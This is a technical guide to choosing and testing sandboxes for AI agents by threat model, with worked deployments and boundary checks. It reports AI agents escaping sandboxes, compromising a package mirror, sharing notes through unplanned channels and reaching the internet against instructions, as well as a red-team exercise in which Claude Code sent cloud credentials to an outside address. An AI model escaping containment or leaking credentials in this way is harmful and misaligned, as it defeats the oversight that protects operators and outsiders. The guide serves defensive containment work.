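The network boundary therefore also has to cover supporting services. GitLab's *サンドボックスの閉鎖性は、AIエージェントが到達できる範囲で決まる*, a post in Japanese, recommends treating any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it were exposed to the internet, and letting a package proxy connect only to the registries it serves. According to GitLab, OpenAI's agents compromised the mirror within about 30 minutes of the start of testing. Short sessions still help, but half an hour may be long enough for a capable model to compromise a service.

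Little evidence favors a microVM over gVisor at this level, so a team that already runs gVisor well, with short sessions and an independent network boundary, has no strong reason to switch.

#### Level 4

At level 4, later attempts build on what earlier ones found. At grades 1 and 2, the team can remove most of that advantage by rebuilding the microVM for every session and sharing no caches or notes between sessions. At grade 3, a single overlooked channel between sessions would put other customers at risk, so each customer needs separate machines.

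At grade 4, those machines should also share no network, storage or administration with anything else. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos* quotes Rafe Pilling of the security firm Sophos as saying that tests like OpenAI's belong in an environment completely cut off from the internet. The table's recommendations here are based on reasoning and on past failures of weaker arrangements, not on tests of dedicated machines. Sometimes it's better not to run the work, or to run it with a less capable model.

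### Check the cost and get the risk accepted

How much a boundary slows an agent depends on what its programs do. According to Anthropic's deployment guide, gVisor adds almost no overhead to pure computation and makes simple system calls about twice as slow, but programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower. The support agent's scripts mostly open one log file and count things in it, so gVisor would suit them. A coding agent that builds a project from thousands of small files might become too slow to use.

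If a step doesn't run in the sandbox, the team can try the other kind of separate kernel or move that step to a service outside the sandbox. It can also return to step 1 and remove enough reach to lower the grade. If it just switches to a weaker boundary, the written threat model no longer justifies the sandbox.

Strong isolation can also interfere with a company's own security tools. Anthropic's business customers asked why their endpoint detection software, which monitors computers for signs of attack, couldn't see inside Cowork's virtual machine. The same isolation that contained the agent blocked this software. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring and advises other developers to plan early for customers' questions about it.

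Teams should also be wary of a stronger design they would have to build themselves. In Anthropic's products, the standard hypervisors, system-call filters and gVisor held up, but the company's custom proxy failed.

At step 6, somebody has to accept the risks that the boundary doesn't cover. AISI designed its sandboxing guidance for case-by-case decisions between technical leads and senior responsible owners. That pairing makes sense because the lead can judge what the boundary is likely to withstand and the owner has the authority to accept a loss. For the support agent, the entry might read: "Flaws in both gVisor and the host kernel could expose other customers' email. Accepted by the head of customer support until 1 June, or until we change the model."

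### When stronger isolation pays for itself

The table gives a minimum. To decide whether to go beyond it, a team can compare the losses it expects to avoid with the extra cost. Stronger isolation pays when

*h* × *d* × *L* > *C*

Here *h* is the number of hostile runs a year, meaning sessions in which code tries to escape. *d* is the reduction in the probability that such a run succeeds, *L* is the average loss per escape, and *C* is the extra yearly cost, including people's time.

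The two examples below use invented figures. In both, the weaker boundary fails in 5% of hostile runs and the stronger one in 0.5%, so the probability of failure falls by 0.045.

| | Illustration 1: a hosted service | Illustration 2: one person's laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile runs a year | 100 | 0.5 |
| Fall in escape probability | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Escapes prevented a year | 4.5 | 0.0225 |
| Loss per escape | $2 million | $20,000 |
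| Yearly benefit | $9 million | $450 |

On these figures, the service should pay for stronger isolation at almost any realistic price. If the laptop owner's time is worth $100 an hour, four and a half hours of setup and workarounds a year would cancel out the whole benefit to her.

The number of hostile runs depends on who supplies the code. Tenants write their own, so every session in which a tenant tries to escape is a hostile run. Attackers who can only write what the agent reads must first get an injection past the model. Anthropic reports that on Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5% to 6% of the time within 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. At 0.1%, it would take 100,000 hostile documents a year to produce the 100 runs in the first illustration, and 500 to produce the 0.5 in the second. Counting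 every successful injection as a hostile run may still overstate the total, because many attackers who gain control of an agent will take what it can already reach and never try to escape.

#### Varying the inputs

Working backwards from the cost is often easier. Suppose the stronger isolation costs the hosted service $200,000 a year. It breaks even if it lowers the chance of escape by 0.001 per hostile run, because 100 hostile runs a year × 0.001 × $2 million per escape is $200,000. The team then only has to judge whether the stronger boundary would prevent at least one escape per thousand hostile runs.

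For the laptop, ten times as many hostile runs would raise the benefit to $4,500. If the laptop also holds logins to an employer's production systems, an escape could cost $1 million, which would raise the benefit to $22,500 even with 0.5 hostile runs. Removing the logins would probably be cheaper than either a stronger sandbox or the loss.

The $9 million benefit in the first illustration is almost certainly too high. It assumes that the company would suffer about five escapes a year, at $2 million each, without changing anything in response. If the company instead shut the service down after the first escape and repaired it, it would bear the loss only once. Assuming the runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape in 100 runs is about 99% with the weaker boundary and 39% with the stronger one. The benefit is then about 0.6 × $2 million, or $1.2 million. That could still justify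 a lot of engineering, but it is less than a seventh of the original figure.

#### Where the test breaks down

Nobody has good figures for escape probabilities. The Oxford and AISI container benchmark can't supply them because the researchers planted the weaknesses, and Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026) notes that the original tests found no new flaws.

The formula also misleads when one flaw affects every sandbox. LinuxInsider's *Edera Is Closing the GPU Security Gap for Autonomous AI* quotes Alex Zenla, whose company sells hypervisor-based isolation. Zenla warns that every tenant on a shared kernel is another potential attacker, and that one kernel bug can expose the secrets and customer data on the whole machine.

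Suppose a service has 500 customers, and each customer breach costs $2 million. If each customer has a separate 1% chance of a breach in a year, the service can expect about five breaches a year, costing $10 million. If instead a single flaw has a 1% chance each year of exposing all 500 together, the expected yearly loss is still $10 million, but the breach would cost $1 billion when it happened. A company that could absorb five breaches a year might not survive a loss that large, so it may sensibly pay more for isolation than the average loss would justify.

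Irreversible harm doesn't fit the formula, because money can't put it right and the people who suffer it may be outsiders who gain nothing from the savings. At grade 4, a team shouldn't use a favourable calculation to justify going below the minimum in the table.

### Four positions on how much isolation agents need

Published advice varies a great deal, partly because people have different deployments in mind.

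#### Containers are enough for one user's own work

Anthropic's guide comes close to this position. It recommends operating-system-level sandboxing for many individual developers and automated build jobs because it is a large improvement and takes little setup. This kind of sandbox shares the host kernel, as a container does.

A light sandbox that always applies is probably safer than relying on users to review permission prompts. Claude Code users approved about 93% of the prompts they saw, so the prompts can't have provided much protection. When Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox, the number of prompts fell by 84%.

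However, a developer's laptop may also hold other people's data. If it has a saved login to a company's cloud account, an escape could be grade 3. The case for containers is good if the developer keeps such logins off the machine and gives the agent mostly her own material, but it no longer applies once she has the agent test a stranger's pull request.

#### All generated code needs a microVM

The *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, an open scheme for scoring sandboxes, includes a checklist whose first question is how much the user trusts the code. It classes generated code as untrusted and requires a microVM or a unikernel (a program built together with its own small kernel) to run it. Code that the user wrote and reviewed can run behind a weaker boundary. In *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) recommend a microVM with detection of attempted violations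 for code from untrusted users. Podala Narasimha would accept either gVisor or Kata for generated code.

A uniform rule has advantages. It doesn't require knowing who influenced a generated script, which nobody can reliably tell, and it still holds if the agent later starts reading riskier material. A hosting company can also build the microVM service once and use it for every customer.

The rule is a good default for hosted services but a poor one to apply to everyone. On an individual's computer, the extra trouble it involves may lead some people to use no sandbox at all. The checklist also excludes gVisor, although the evidence doesn't clearly show that it is weaker than a microVM.

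#### Credentials and network limits matter more than the sandbox

Cohen and Fogel argue that a microVM with cloud credentials inside it is not meaningfully more secure than a container with the same credentials. In *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, georgebuilds says the most common setup combines a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, and calls it "a false sense of security".

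In a similar internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included instructions to read cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeated trials. The model's defences had little to detect because the instructions came from the user. Blocking the connection or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach would have prevented the theft, but a stronger sandbox with the same settings would not have.

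The software company Octopus Deploy argues that if the tools of a shared business agent that performs specific tasks are ordinary web services, existing access controls can secure them and the term "sandbox" has little meaning. This is reasonable for agents that can't run code of their own.

Most of the incidents described so far support putting credentials and the network first. But the sandbox still matters. Under a rule in the taxonomy, a control enforced inside the sandbox can't be stronger than the sandbox, because code that escapes also gets past the control. The rule doesn't apply to a credential proxy on another machine. On a shared server, though, an escape can expose other customers' data even if the agent holds no credentials. A service with many tenants therefore can't stop after fixing credentials and network access, though a single user may be able to.

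#### Ordinary virtual machines no longer suffice for cyber-capable models

After GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped from QEMU, Trail of Bits advised treating such agents as an advanced persistent threat, meaning a skilled attacker who keeps working on the same target. Its recommendations include a minimal design such as Firecracker, narrow permissions, active monitoring, time limits and a clean environment for every use. Schneier (2026) commented "It won't work" when relaying the conclusion in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*.

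The case against ordinary virtual machines is convincing at level 3. The test can be questioned because the host had weaknesses and the model was told to escape, which an agent summarising trusted files would not be, but applying patches quickly would not have been enough to prevent the last escape. At level 2, a well-patched ordinary virtual machine is still a reasonable choice.

### How three published schemes divide the problem

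#### AISI's three axes

AISI's sandboxing protocol classifies isolation along three separate axes:

- **Tooling** covers which tools the model can use and whether it can run code.
- **Host** covers how well the sandbox prevents the model from escaping or compromising the machine.
- **Network** covers the model's contact with outside systems, including the internet.

Separating the axes helps because tasks need different combinations of them. A model that only answers questions, without tools, needs little host isolation. One that tests suspicious programs needs strong host isolation but may not need network access. The table above mainly covers the host axis, and steps 1 and 2 cover the other two.

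AISI provides plugins for Docker Compose, Kubernetes and Proxmox. Proxmox manages full virtual machines, and AISI recommends it for high-risk evaluations. When AISI released the plugins, it was mainly concerned that agents might damage infrastructure by accident, but it was also running more tests that deliberately ask agents to escape. Those two kinds of work belong at opposite ends of the attacker scale, so one setting would not suit both. AISI's later Engineering Playbook keeps this approach and describes the isolation layer as matching containment to the risk of the work.

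#### METR's two levels

METR offers evaluators two isolation levels, standard and strict. At the standard level, the sandbox is usually an ordinary container, and each task sets its own network access. The strict level removes the containers' special privileges, allows network access only if the evaluator's settings enable it, and runs the sandbox on a hardened runtime. That runtime is an AWS Nitro Sandbox if the installation uses them by default, and usually gVisor otherwise.

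METR recommends the strict level for every evaluation that can run at it. The table instead starts with the lightest boundary and adds strength when the threat model requires it. Starting with strong isolation suits METR because it tests capable models and most of its tasks run unchanged at strict. It also saves evaluators from grading each task's isolation needs.

Some evaluations need something between the two levels. In a human evaluation, a person logs in to the sandbox remotely, which the strict level doesn't allow. METR lets the evaluator choose a hardened runtime at the standard level. This gives the sandbox a separate kernel, but the containers keep their privileges and, as far as the runtime allows, the task keeps its own network settings.

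The main exception is the ordinary container that METR uses for GPU work. At the strict setting, the other parts of the task keep their hardened runtime, and the evaluator's network limits still apply. The table above limits ordinary containers to levels 0 and 1, so a GPU task that runs a stranger's code needs compensating measures such as dedicated machines. The exception reflects METR's installation, since gVisor (2026) describes running agents in gVisor on a machine with NVIDIA drivers.

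At both levels, METR keeps the model provider's key away from the agent. A trusted program outside the sandbox makes every model call through a proxy. According to METR, even that program never has the provider's key, only a short-lived token.

#### The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy's layer scores

The taxonomy compares products by scoring each of seven layers from 0 to 4 for strength. A score of 0 means no enforcement, 1 means the sandboxed code can ignore the control, and 2 means a separate program enforces it. A score of 3 means the kernel enforces the control in a way that nobody can undo during the session, and 4 means the product uses hardware virtualization or removes the protected thing from the sandbox. A second score, from 0 to 3, rates how finely the operator can adjust the control.

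georgebuilds gives an example that combines E2B, a service built on Firecracker microVMs, with a policy tool called Warden. The combined score is the higher of the two at each layer. The table shows only the strength scores.

| Layer | E2B | Warden | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Resource limits | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Filesystem | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Network | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Credentials | 1 | 2 | 2 |
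| Control of actions | None | 2 | 2 |
| Logging and audit | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Fixed thresholds convert these scores into threat ratings. For example, the taxonomy counts data theft as addressed if the filesystem, network and credential layers all score at least 2. E2B scores below 2 on credentials because the agent can read secrets from environment variables. Adding Warden raises that score to 2, so the combination meets the threshold. This assumes that the two products work together and that the agent can't bypass either, which a team would have to test.

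The scores are much less useful for choosing between isolation designs. gVisor gets a 3, the same as a container or process with a seccomp filter, even though escaping from gVisor normally takes an extra flaw. Firecracker and Kata both get a 4, and an ordinary QEMU virtual machine presumably would too, because it also relies on processor virtualization. The thresholds are also hard to reconcile with the checklist, because escape counts as addressed if compute isolation scores 3 and resource limits score 2, but the checklist requires a 4 for generated code.

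TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, identifies two other gaps. The taxonomy has no layer for what happens after containment fails, such as an automatic shutdown or credential replacement. Its logging score also doesn't account for how quickly an alert reaches a person. The writer tried to score OpenAI's test environment after the Hugging Face break-in and found that OpenAI had published too little to score most layers. The network looked like a 2, which passes the taxonomy's threshold, yet it failed.

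Nearly all the published scores are based on documentation, and georgebuilds has marked the first version as awaiting community review. The project also supplies a program that tests the seven layers from inside a running sandbox. The program can't detect monitoring that runs outside the sandbox, but for the other layers a team's own result is better evidence than a score based on documentation.

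## Four deployments worked from threat model to sandbox

The teams below are invented, but the products they choose from and the documented limits of those products are real. The table at the end contains the teams' completed forms.

### A coding agent on a developer's laptop

A developer runs a coding agent on her own projects. She watches it work, installs only packages that the projects already use, and keeps no production logins on the laptop. Because its input is trusted, the model belongs at level 1. The worst credible result is the loss of a few days' work or the theft of a personal token, which is grade 2. An operating-system policy is enough here. Claude Code and Codex both include one, but their defaults differ a lot.

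Anthropic ships Claude Code with the sandbox off. Once the developer turns it on, shell commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders she adds, and she has to approve each new network domain. Commands can still read nearly the whole computer, including credential files, because the sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to protect. The sandbox doesn't cover Claude's file tools, which follow separate permission rules. It also doesn't cover hooks or local tool servers, which run with the developer's full access.

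Two other defaults can leave a command unconfined. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a Linux package is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. The developer normally sees a prompt first, but any rule she has approving the command also approves the retry. She can change both defaults by setting `failIfUnavailable` to true and `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false.

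Codex has stricter defaults. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that Codex applies its sandbox automatically under the default permissions. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands begin with no network access and can write only to the workspace and temporary folders. The project's `.git` folder, which holds its history, and Codex's own configuration are read-only. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex refuses to run a command if the operating system can't enforce a policy. The developer still has to add rules to stop commands from reading `.env` files and other secrets.

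Docker Sandboxes puts the whole agent in a microVM. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes the microVM as the barrier that matters, since the agent has administrator privileges inside it. By default, the agent directly edits the current folder on the host. In clone mode, it can read the repository but edits a private copy, and its changes reach the host only when the developer fetches them.

| | Claude Code's built-in sandbox | Codex's sandbox | Docker Sandboxes |
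|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Operating-system policy | Operating-system policy | MicroVM |
| On by default | No | Yes | Yes, for any agent started through it |
| What code can read | Nearly the whole computer | Most files, unless a rule denies them | The folders shared with it |
| What code can change | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders, except `.git` | The shared folder, or only a copy in clone mode |
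| Network | Asks about each new domain | Off | Approved domains, some of them broad |
| What runs outside | File tools, hooks, local tool servers | Tool servers, connectors, browser tools | Local tool servers |

At level 1, a microVM adds little to a well-configured policy, so the developer can keep the sandbox that comes with her agent. Speed isn't a reason to avoid the microVM. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) reports that a website build took 1 minute 45 seconds on a laptop and 1 minute 29 seconds in the microVM, and attributes the difference to chance. It also describes half an hour spent tracing an apparent build failure to a program that expected a different memory layout.

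Projects that use containers are an exception. Docker commands don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and if the developer exempts them, they run with her full access. Docker Sandboxes gives the agent a private Docker engine with no connection to the one on the host.

#### When she opens a stranger's repository

A stranger's code raises the attacker level to 2, which calls for a separate kernel. The built-in sandboxes also have weaknesses that matter only when the repository is hostile.

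Claude Code reads some of its settings from the repository, and these can name commands to run outside the sandbox. Those commands still go through the usual permission checks. Claude Code ignores these entries if an administrator has turned off unsandboxed retries, or if the developer turns off unsandboxed retries with the `--settings` flag at launch. It still follows the entries if she turns off retries only in her user settings.

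Codex used to have an approval policy for repositories the user hadn't declared safe. It prompted the user before every command that changed something. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* that OpenAI retired this policy in August 2026. Some developers turn off Codex's sandbox and rely on a development container around it. OpenAI advises doing this only with trusted repositories, because a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including the Codex login.

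Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says that the built-in sandbox isn't sufficient for unattended work. One alternative is Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which applies an operating-system policy to the whole Claude Code process, including hooks and tool servers. On Linux, however, the runtime identifies which sensitive files to protect when it starts, so it doesn't protect those in a repository the agent clones later. The sandboxed process also shares the host's kernel.

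A Docker sandbox without a shared folder is a good choice here. The agent clones the stranger's repository inside the microVM, and deleting the sandbox removes the files. Docker uses its own virtual machine monitor, so Firecracker's test results don't apply to it. But at level 2, even an ordinary virtual machine is acceptable if its host is well patched. The developer could also send the work to a cloud session, which Anthropic runs in a virtual machine and OpenAI runs in a container. OpenAI also removes configured secrets before the agent starts and keeps the agent offline by default.

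If she does share a folder, she should check its Git hooks, build files and editor settings after the session. Docker warns that changes to hooks don't appear in `git diff`.

Attackers can also compromise a familiar project. Docker's article reports that on 19 March 2026, attackers took over 76 of the 77 version tags of a GitHub tool that runs the vulnerability scanner Trivy. For about 12 hours, builds that requested the tool by version tag ran code that collected cloud credentials and keys. The developer's assumption about packages already in use therefore holds only if she pins their exact contents, because an attacker can point a version tag at different code.

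#### When the laptop holds production credentials

Production credentials raise the grade to 3 even if every input is trusted, and grade 3 also calls for a separate kernel. The first thing to try is moving the credentials off the laptop. If that works, the grade falls back to 2 and the built-in sandbox is enough.

The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* describes an infrastructure group whose staff usually have cloud credentials, SSH keys and access to systems that affect production on their machines. The group is trialling Docker Sandboxes so that the agent sees only the project folder. It starts with a short list of approved domains and keeps each project's additions in a file in the repository, so that a colleague reviews them. It calls the approach provisional. OpenAI also requires its staff to run Codex in a sandbox and to get approval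 before Codex contacts unfamiliar domains.

Docker's defaults leave two gaps for such a team. The developer's SSH keys never enter the virtual machine, but code inside can use them through a helper program on the host to log in to any server that accepts them. Clone mode also leaves every file in the repository readable, including `.env` files that Git ignores. The team should turn off SSH forwarding and keep secrets outside the repository. API keys are safer because Docker keeps them in a credential proxy outside the virtual machine.

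### A hosted service that runs customers' code

A company lets customers upload spreadsheets and ask an agent to analyse them. The agent writes and runs Python, and many customers' sessions share the same machines. Customers can get the agent to run code of their choice and try again when an attack fails, so the starting level is 3. If one customer's code reads another's spreadsheet, that is grade 3. The company needs a minimal microVM, or gVisor run to the same standard, with short sessions and an independent network boundary. It plans to rent this, so it has to find out what each provider promises about customers attacking each other.

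Union.ai sells a platform for AI and data workflows. Its *Security model* recommends gVisor, a user-space kernel, where several tenants share the system and their input may be hostile. Each tenant still needs a separate environment, tenants must never reuse each other's pods, and every run should have its network blocked. Union.ai warns that its proxy's list of allowed addresses isn't safe against an adversary and that none of its sandbox types protects against side channels.

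According to E2B's *Security and compliance* page, each sandbox runs in its own Firecracker microVM, and one customer's code can't read or reach another's. Different customers' sandboxes never share a kernel, filesystem or memory. E2B explains on another page that it uses microVMs because code that exploits the guest's kernel would still have to escape from Firecracker to reach the host.

E2B's security page contains no threat model and doesn't mention side channels. Customers must sign a confidentiality agreement to read E2B's independent penetration test or its SOC 2 report, an auditor's account of whether the company's controls worked over a period. E2B makes a broader promise than Union.ai, but Union.ai's is easier to use in a threat model because the company states which risks remain for the customer.

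Google Cloud offers both designs and identifies the threat as a malicious tenant that steals another tenant's data from memory or disk. To limit side channels between gVisor sandboxes, it uses core scheduling, a Linux feature that controls which programs may run on the same processor core at the same time. This doesn't cover its microVMs, so a customer who chooses those should ask what limits side channels between them.

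Other providers' stated reasons are more about overhead and compatibility. bunny.net's *Sandboxing* explains that a malicious customer might break out of an ordinary container, and that gVisor prevents this without the overhead of full virtualization. Modal uses both gVisor and virtual machines. By default, its sandboxes can't accept incoming connections or use the customer's other Modal resources. Modal's *VM Sandboxes* lists advantages of virtual machines over gVisor, including more normal Docker behaviour and support for more Linux features. These are good reasons to choose a virtual machine, but they don't show that it is safer.

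The company chooses E2B, with a new sandbox for each session and no internet access. It has to set the network rules itself, because running code in a microVM doesn't by itself block network access. Dreadnode, which makes AI tools for security testing, builds on the same E2B microVMs, and its ordinary sandboxes can still contact public services, according to its *Sandbox isolation and network access*. Before signing, the company should ask E2B about side channels and whether code that escaped to the host could change the network rules. Until E2B answers, the company should list these points under assumptions and exclusions.

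A free plan could reverse the choice. If anyone can open accounts cheaply, an attacker can keep trying, and the level rises to 4. For a grade 3 escape, level 4 calls for separate machines for each customer. Keeping free accounts on their own machines, where they can store only disposable data, would be cheaper. An escape there would be grade 1, so a microVM rebuilt for every session would be enough.

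### Training on shared machines with GPUs

A lab trains a coding agent by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt runs in a new sandbox for a few minutes, and thousands run at once. Most tasks need only CPUs, but some require the model to write programs for a GPU.

New sandboxes would normally keep the attacker below level 4, but in training the model can carry a discovery from one attempt to the next. If an attempt gets a high score by breaking a rule, later attempts become more likely to break the same rule. More attempts also mean more chances to escape. If one in a million attempts ended in an escape, a lab running three million a day should expect about three a day.

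The lab therefore plans for level 4. Its cluster also holds other teams' work and the weights of finished models, so an escape could be grade 3. This combination calls for dedicated machines. The whole training run can count as one customer, so its sandboxes may share those machines with each other but not with anyone else's work.

#### Choosing the sandbox for ordinary tasks

On the dedicated machines, the lab still needs a boundary between the attempts and the host. Engineers at Tencent chose gVisor as their default for this kind of training, and Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) report running millions of gVisor sandboxes a day.

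Google Cloud's figures help explain gVisor's appeal at this scale. A gVisor sandbox starts in less than 200 milliseconds, while a microVM takes about one to two seconds. Each microVM also reserves a quarter of a processor and 130 MiB of memory as overhead, so 10,000 simultaneous microVMs would need 2,500 processors and about 1.2 TiB of memory before running any tasks. gVisor's overhead depends on the workload, and Google recommends microVMs for programs that make very many small file operations, so a lab that mostly runs software builds should time both.

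#### Limits that can make up for a weaker GPU boundary

For GPU tasks, Google offers only its gVisor sandboxes. These support several NVIDIA GPUs, including the A100 and H100, but not the older V100 and P100. They run only programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, and only with certain driver versions. They also lack RDMA, which lets machines read each other's memory directly. Large training jobs often depend on RDMA, but only the code the model writes has to run in the sandbox. The job that updates the model runs the lab's own reviewed code, so it can stay outside.

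gVisor doesn't stop every flaw in the GPU driver, so the lab adds limits around the GPU tasks:

- Each sandbox gets a whole GPU.
- GPU tasks run on their own machines, away from the ordinary tasks and from the cluster's system services.
- Sandboxes have no internet access and can't reach the cloud metadata service.
- Every container has a processor and memory limit.
- The lab wipes and restarts the machines between batches, including the GPU's memory.

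If an agent only needs to call a model that runs on a GPU, the lab can avoid much of this. gVisor's developers built a demonstration in which three agents run in separate sandboxes without GPUs and send requests to a model server in another sandbox, on a machine with eight GPUs. They turned off some authentication to keep the demonstration simple, so the lab shouldn't copy the settings. The design doesn't help when the task is to write GPU code, because the server would have to run that code.

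The main remaining risk is a driver flaw that lets one attempt take over a machine and read or alter other attempts. The lab accepts this risk because the damage stays within one training run, although it could make the scores worthless. If gVisor didn't support the GPU, the lab would run the tasks in ordinary containers, as in METR's exception, and give each task a whole machine.

### A cyber evaluation with safeguards off

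A lab wants to know whether its new model can break into a well-defended company. The testers switch off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse, because a refusal would hide what it can do. They tell it to attack a practice network and give it many attempts and a large token budget.

This meets the definition of level 4 because the model may be able to find new flaws, has instructions to use them, and keeps trying. Separating the runs completely might lower the level to 3, but in the July 2026 incident OpenAI's agents found an unplanned way to share notes, so the team shouldn't rely on that separation.

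The grade is 4 because escaped code could attack organisations that have nothing to do with the test. The team should keep the grade at 4 even if the practice network is disconnected, and list the disconnection as an assumption. Disconnecting the network would lower the grade on paper because the inventory would then contain no route to an outsider, but OpenAI and Anthropic both had test environments that could reach the internet, contrary to the threat model or the instructions.

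At this level and grade, the team should run the test only on dedicated machines without shared services. An ordinary hosted microVM isn't enough. Dreadnode gives its evaluation sandboxes a narrower network boundary than its interactive ones, which is sensible for less dangerous evaluations. For this one, the team would also have to know that nobody else's work runs on the underlying machines.

#### What must change besides the sandbox

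Before the run begins, the test network needs to contain everything the model may use, including packages, tools and documentation. It shouldn't have a package mirror or name server that connects to anything outside the network.

The model may be the hardest part to disconnect. A lab can run its own model on machines inside the isolated network, but escaped code could then reach the model's weights. Outside testers usually have to call the provider's servers. In that case, the harness should run outside the practice network and pass only text between that network and the provider, with the provider's web search and other hosted tools turned off.

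The practice company needs a name and network addresses that belong to nobody, so that a model connected to real systems by mistake is less likely to attack a real organisation that resembles its target. The instructions also have to be true, because a model that has been told everything around it is simulated has less reason to stop when it reaches a real system. Every task should have a solution that someone has checked, to avoid repeating one cause of the July incident.

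Someone with the authority to stop the run should watch it throughout and stop it whenever an alert has no explanation. A successful run may produce a working attack on real software, so the lab should keep the transcripts on isolated storage while it reports the flaw to the software's maintainers.

Two risks remain even then. A flaw in the harness could let more than text through the link to the model, and a person could carry something dangerous out by mistake. The owner of the evaluation has to explicitly accept each one. If a task can't work without the live internet, the team shouldn't run it.

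### The four forms side by side

| Field | Laptop | Hosted service | GPU training | Cyber evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | The developer, the model, authors of packages already in use | Every customer, the model, package authors | The model in training, task writers, package authors | A model told to attack, task writers |
| Reach | Project folder, approved domains | One customer's files | Task files, scoring program, sometimes one GPU | Practice network, link to the model |
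| Breaches | Code changes a file outside the project or sends out a token | Code reads another customer's file | An attempt runs code on the host or alters its score | Code contacts any system outside the practice network |
| Consequences | Grade 2: lost work or a stolen personal token | Grade 3: exposure of other customers' data | Grade 3: damage to other teams' work or theft of model weights | Grade 4: an attack on outsiders |
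| Attacker level | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Assumptions | She watches the agent and has pinned her packages | Escaped code can't change the network rules | No other work runs on the machines | No route to the internet exists |
| Exclusions | New flaws in the host kernel | Side channels, until the provider explains its defences | Attempts within one run reading each other's files | Damage inside the practice network |
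| Choice | The agent's built-in sandbox, with secrets unreadable | A new Firecracker microVM for each session, without internet access | gVisor on dedicated machines, with whole GPUs | Dedicated, disconnected machines without shared services |
| Risk left over | A leak through an approved domain, or damage to the project itself | A new flaw in Firecracker or the host kernel | A GPU driver flaw that corrupts the run | A flaw in the link to the model, or a human mistake |
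| What would reverse the choice | A stranger's repository or a production login: use a microVM | Cheap accounts: use separate machines | An unsupported GPU: use containers, with one task per machine | A need for the live internet: don't run the test |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or when she adds a tool or login | 1 March 2027, or before the company launches a free plan | Before each training run, or when the driver changes | Before every evaluation |

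## Test the boundary and revise the threat model

Each choice in the four forms depends on assumptions, such as "no route to the internet exists". OpenAI relied on that assumption in July and September 2026, and it was false both times. A team can start to answer Shostack's last question, whether it did a good job, by checking its assumptions.

### Turn each assumption into a check

A check consists of an action to try, the expected result, and what a different result would mean. Writing down the expected result first helps, because almost any output can look reasonable afterwards. The checks should run inside a sandbox that the usual harness started, with the same image, account and settings as a real session.

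A script should run the checks, not the agent. If a model reports that it couldn't get out, the team can't tell whether the boundary held or the model didn't try hard. Models also increasingly notice when someone is testing them. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra.

The hosted spreadsheet service might use these checks:

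| Assumption | Check | Expected result | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code has few privileges and can change only its workspace | List its privileges and mounts, then try to create a file elsewhere | The lists match the form and the write fails | The reach entry is wrong, and some grades may be too low |
| Code can't reach the internet | Contact a server the team owns, by name and by address | Both attempts fail and the server's log is empty | Data can leave, however strong the sandbox is |
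| The sandbox holds no credentials | Search files and environment variables, and query the metadata service | The search finds nothing and the service doesn't answer | Anyone who controls the agent can take them, so replace them |
| Customers can't reach each other's data | Put a random phrase in one test customer's sandbox and look for it from another's | The phrase doesn't appear | A grade 3 breach is already possible |
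| Nothing survives a session | Leave a marked file and a running program, delete the sandbox and start a new one | Both are gone | An attacker can build on earlier sessions |
| Staff can stop a session | Order a stop during a harmless long task | Output ends within the agreed time | A breach may do more damage than its grade allows for |

The first check should list the privileges the agent actually has. Under METR's strict isolation, an agent may still run as the administrator, "root", but the account keeps only six of its usual powers, so checking only the account's name would raise a false alarm.

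The check between customers has to include shared services. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* dates the first note on the package mirror to 12 May, when an agent asked the others for a missing file. A tester could have found this channel by saving the test phrase to the mirror from one sandbox and trying to read it from the other, but not by comparing the two sandboxes' own files.

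Deleting a sandbox may not end it immediately, because programs often get time to shut down. METR rejects any task whose settings would delay the shutdown by more than 30 seconds. A team can test its own limit by deleting a sandbox that is running a program that ignores requests to stop.

### Results that mislead

A failed connection to a hostname does not prove that traffic to the server is blocked. To connect by name, a program first looks up the server's numeric address. If only the lookup fails, code that already has the address may still get through. The team should therefore test connections by both hostname and numeric address, including IPv6 addresses if the network supports them.

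The lookup itself can also carry data out. To check, the team can look up a random name under a domain it owns and see whether the request appears in that domain's logs.

A successful DNS lookup doesn't show that a sandbox can reach the server. On METR's more restricted Kata networks, names resolve to placeholder addresses, and a proxy decides which requests to forward. METR removes health checks that only open a connection, because they would always pass on those networks. An open connection may mean only that something between the sandbox and the server answered. A safer test is to have the server return a random phrase and check whether it arrives.

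A connection can also fail because the test server is down or the script has a typo. Testers should therefore check that the same script succeeds from an ordinary machine before they count its failure inside the sandbox as a pass.

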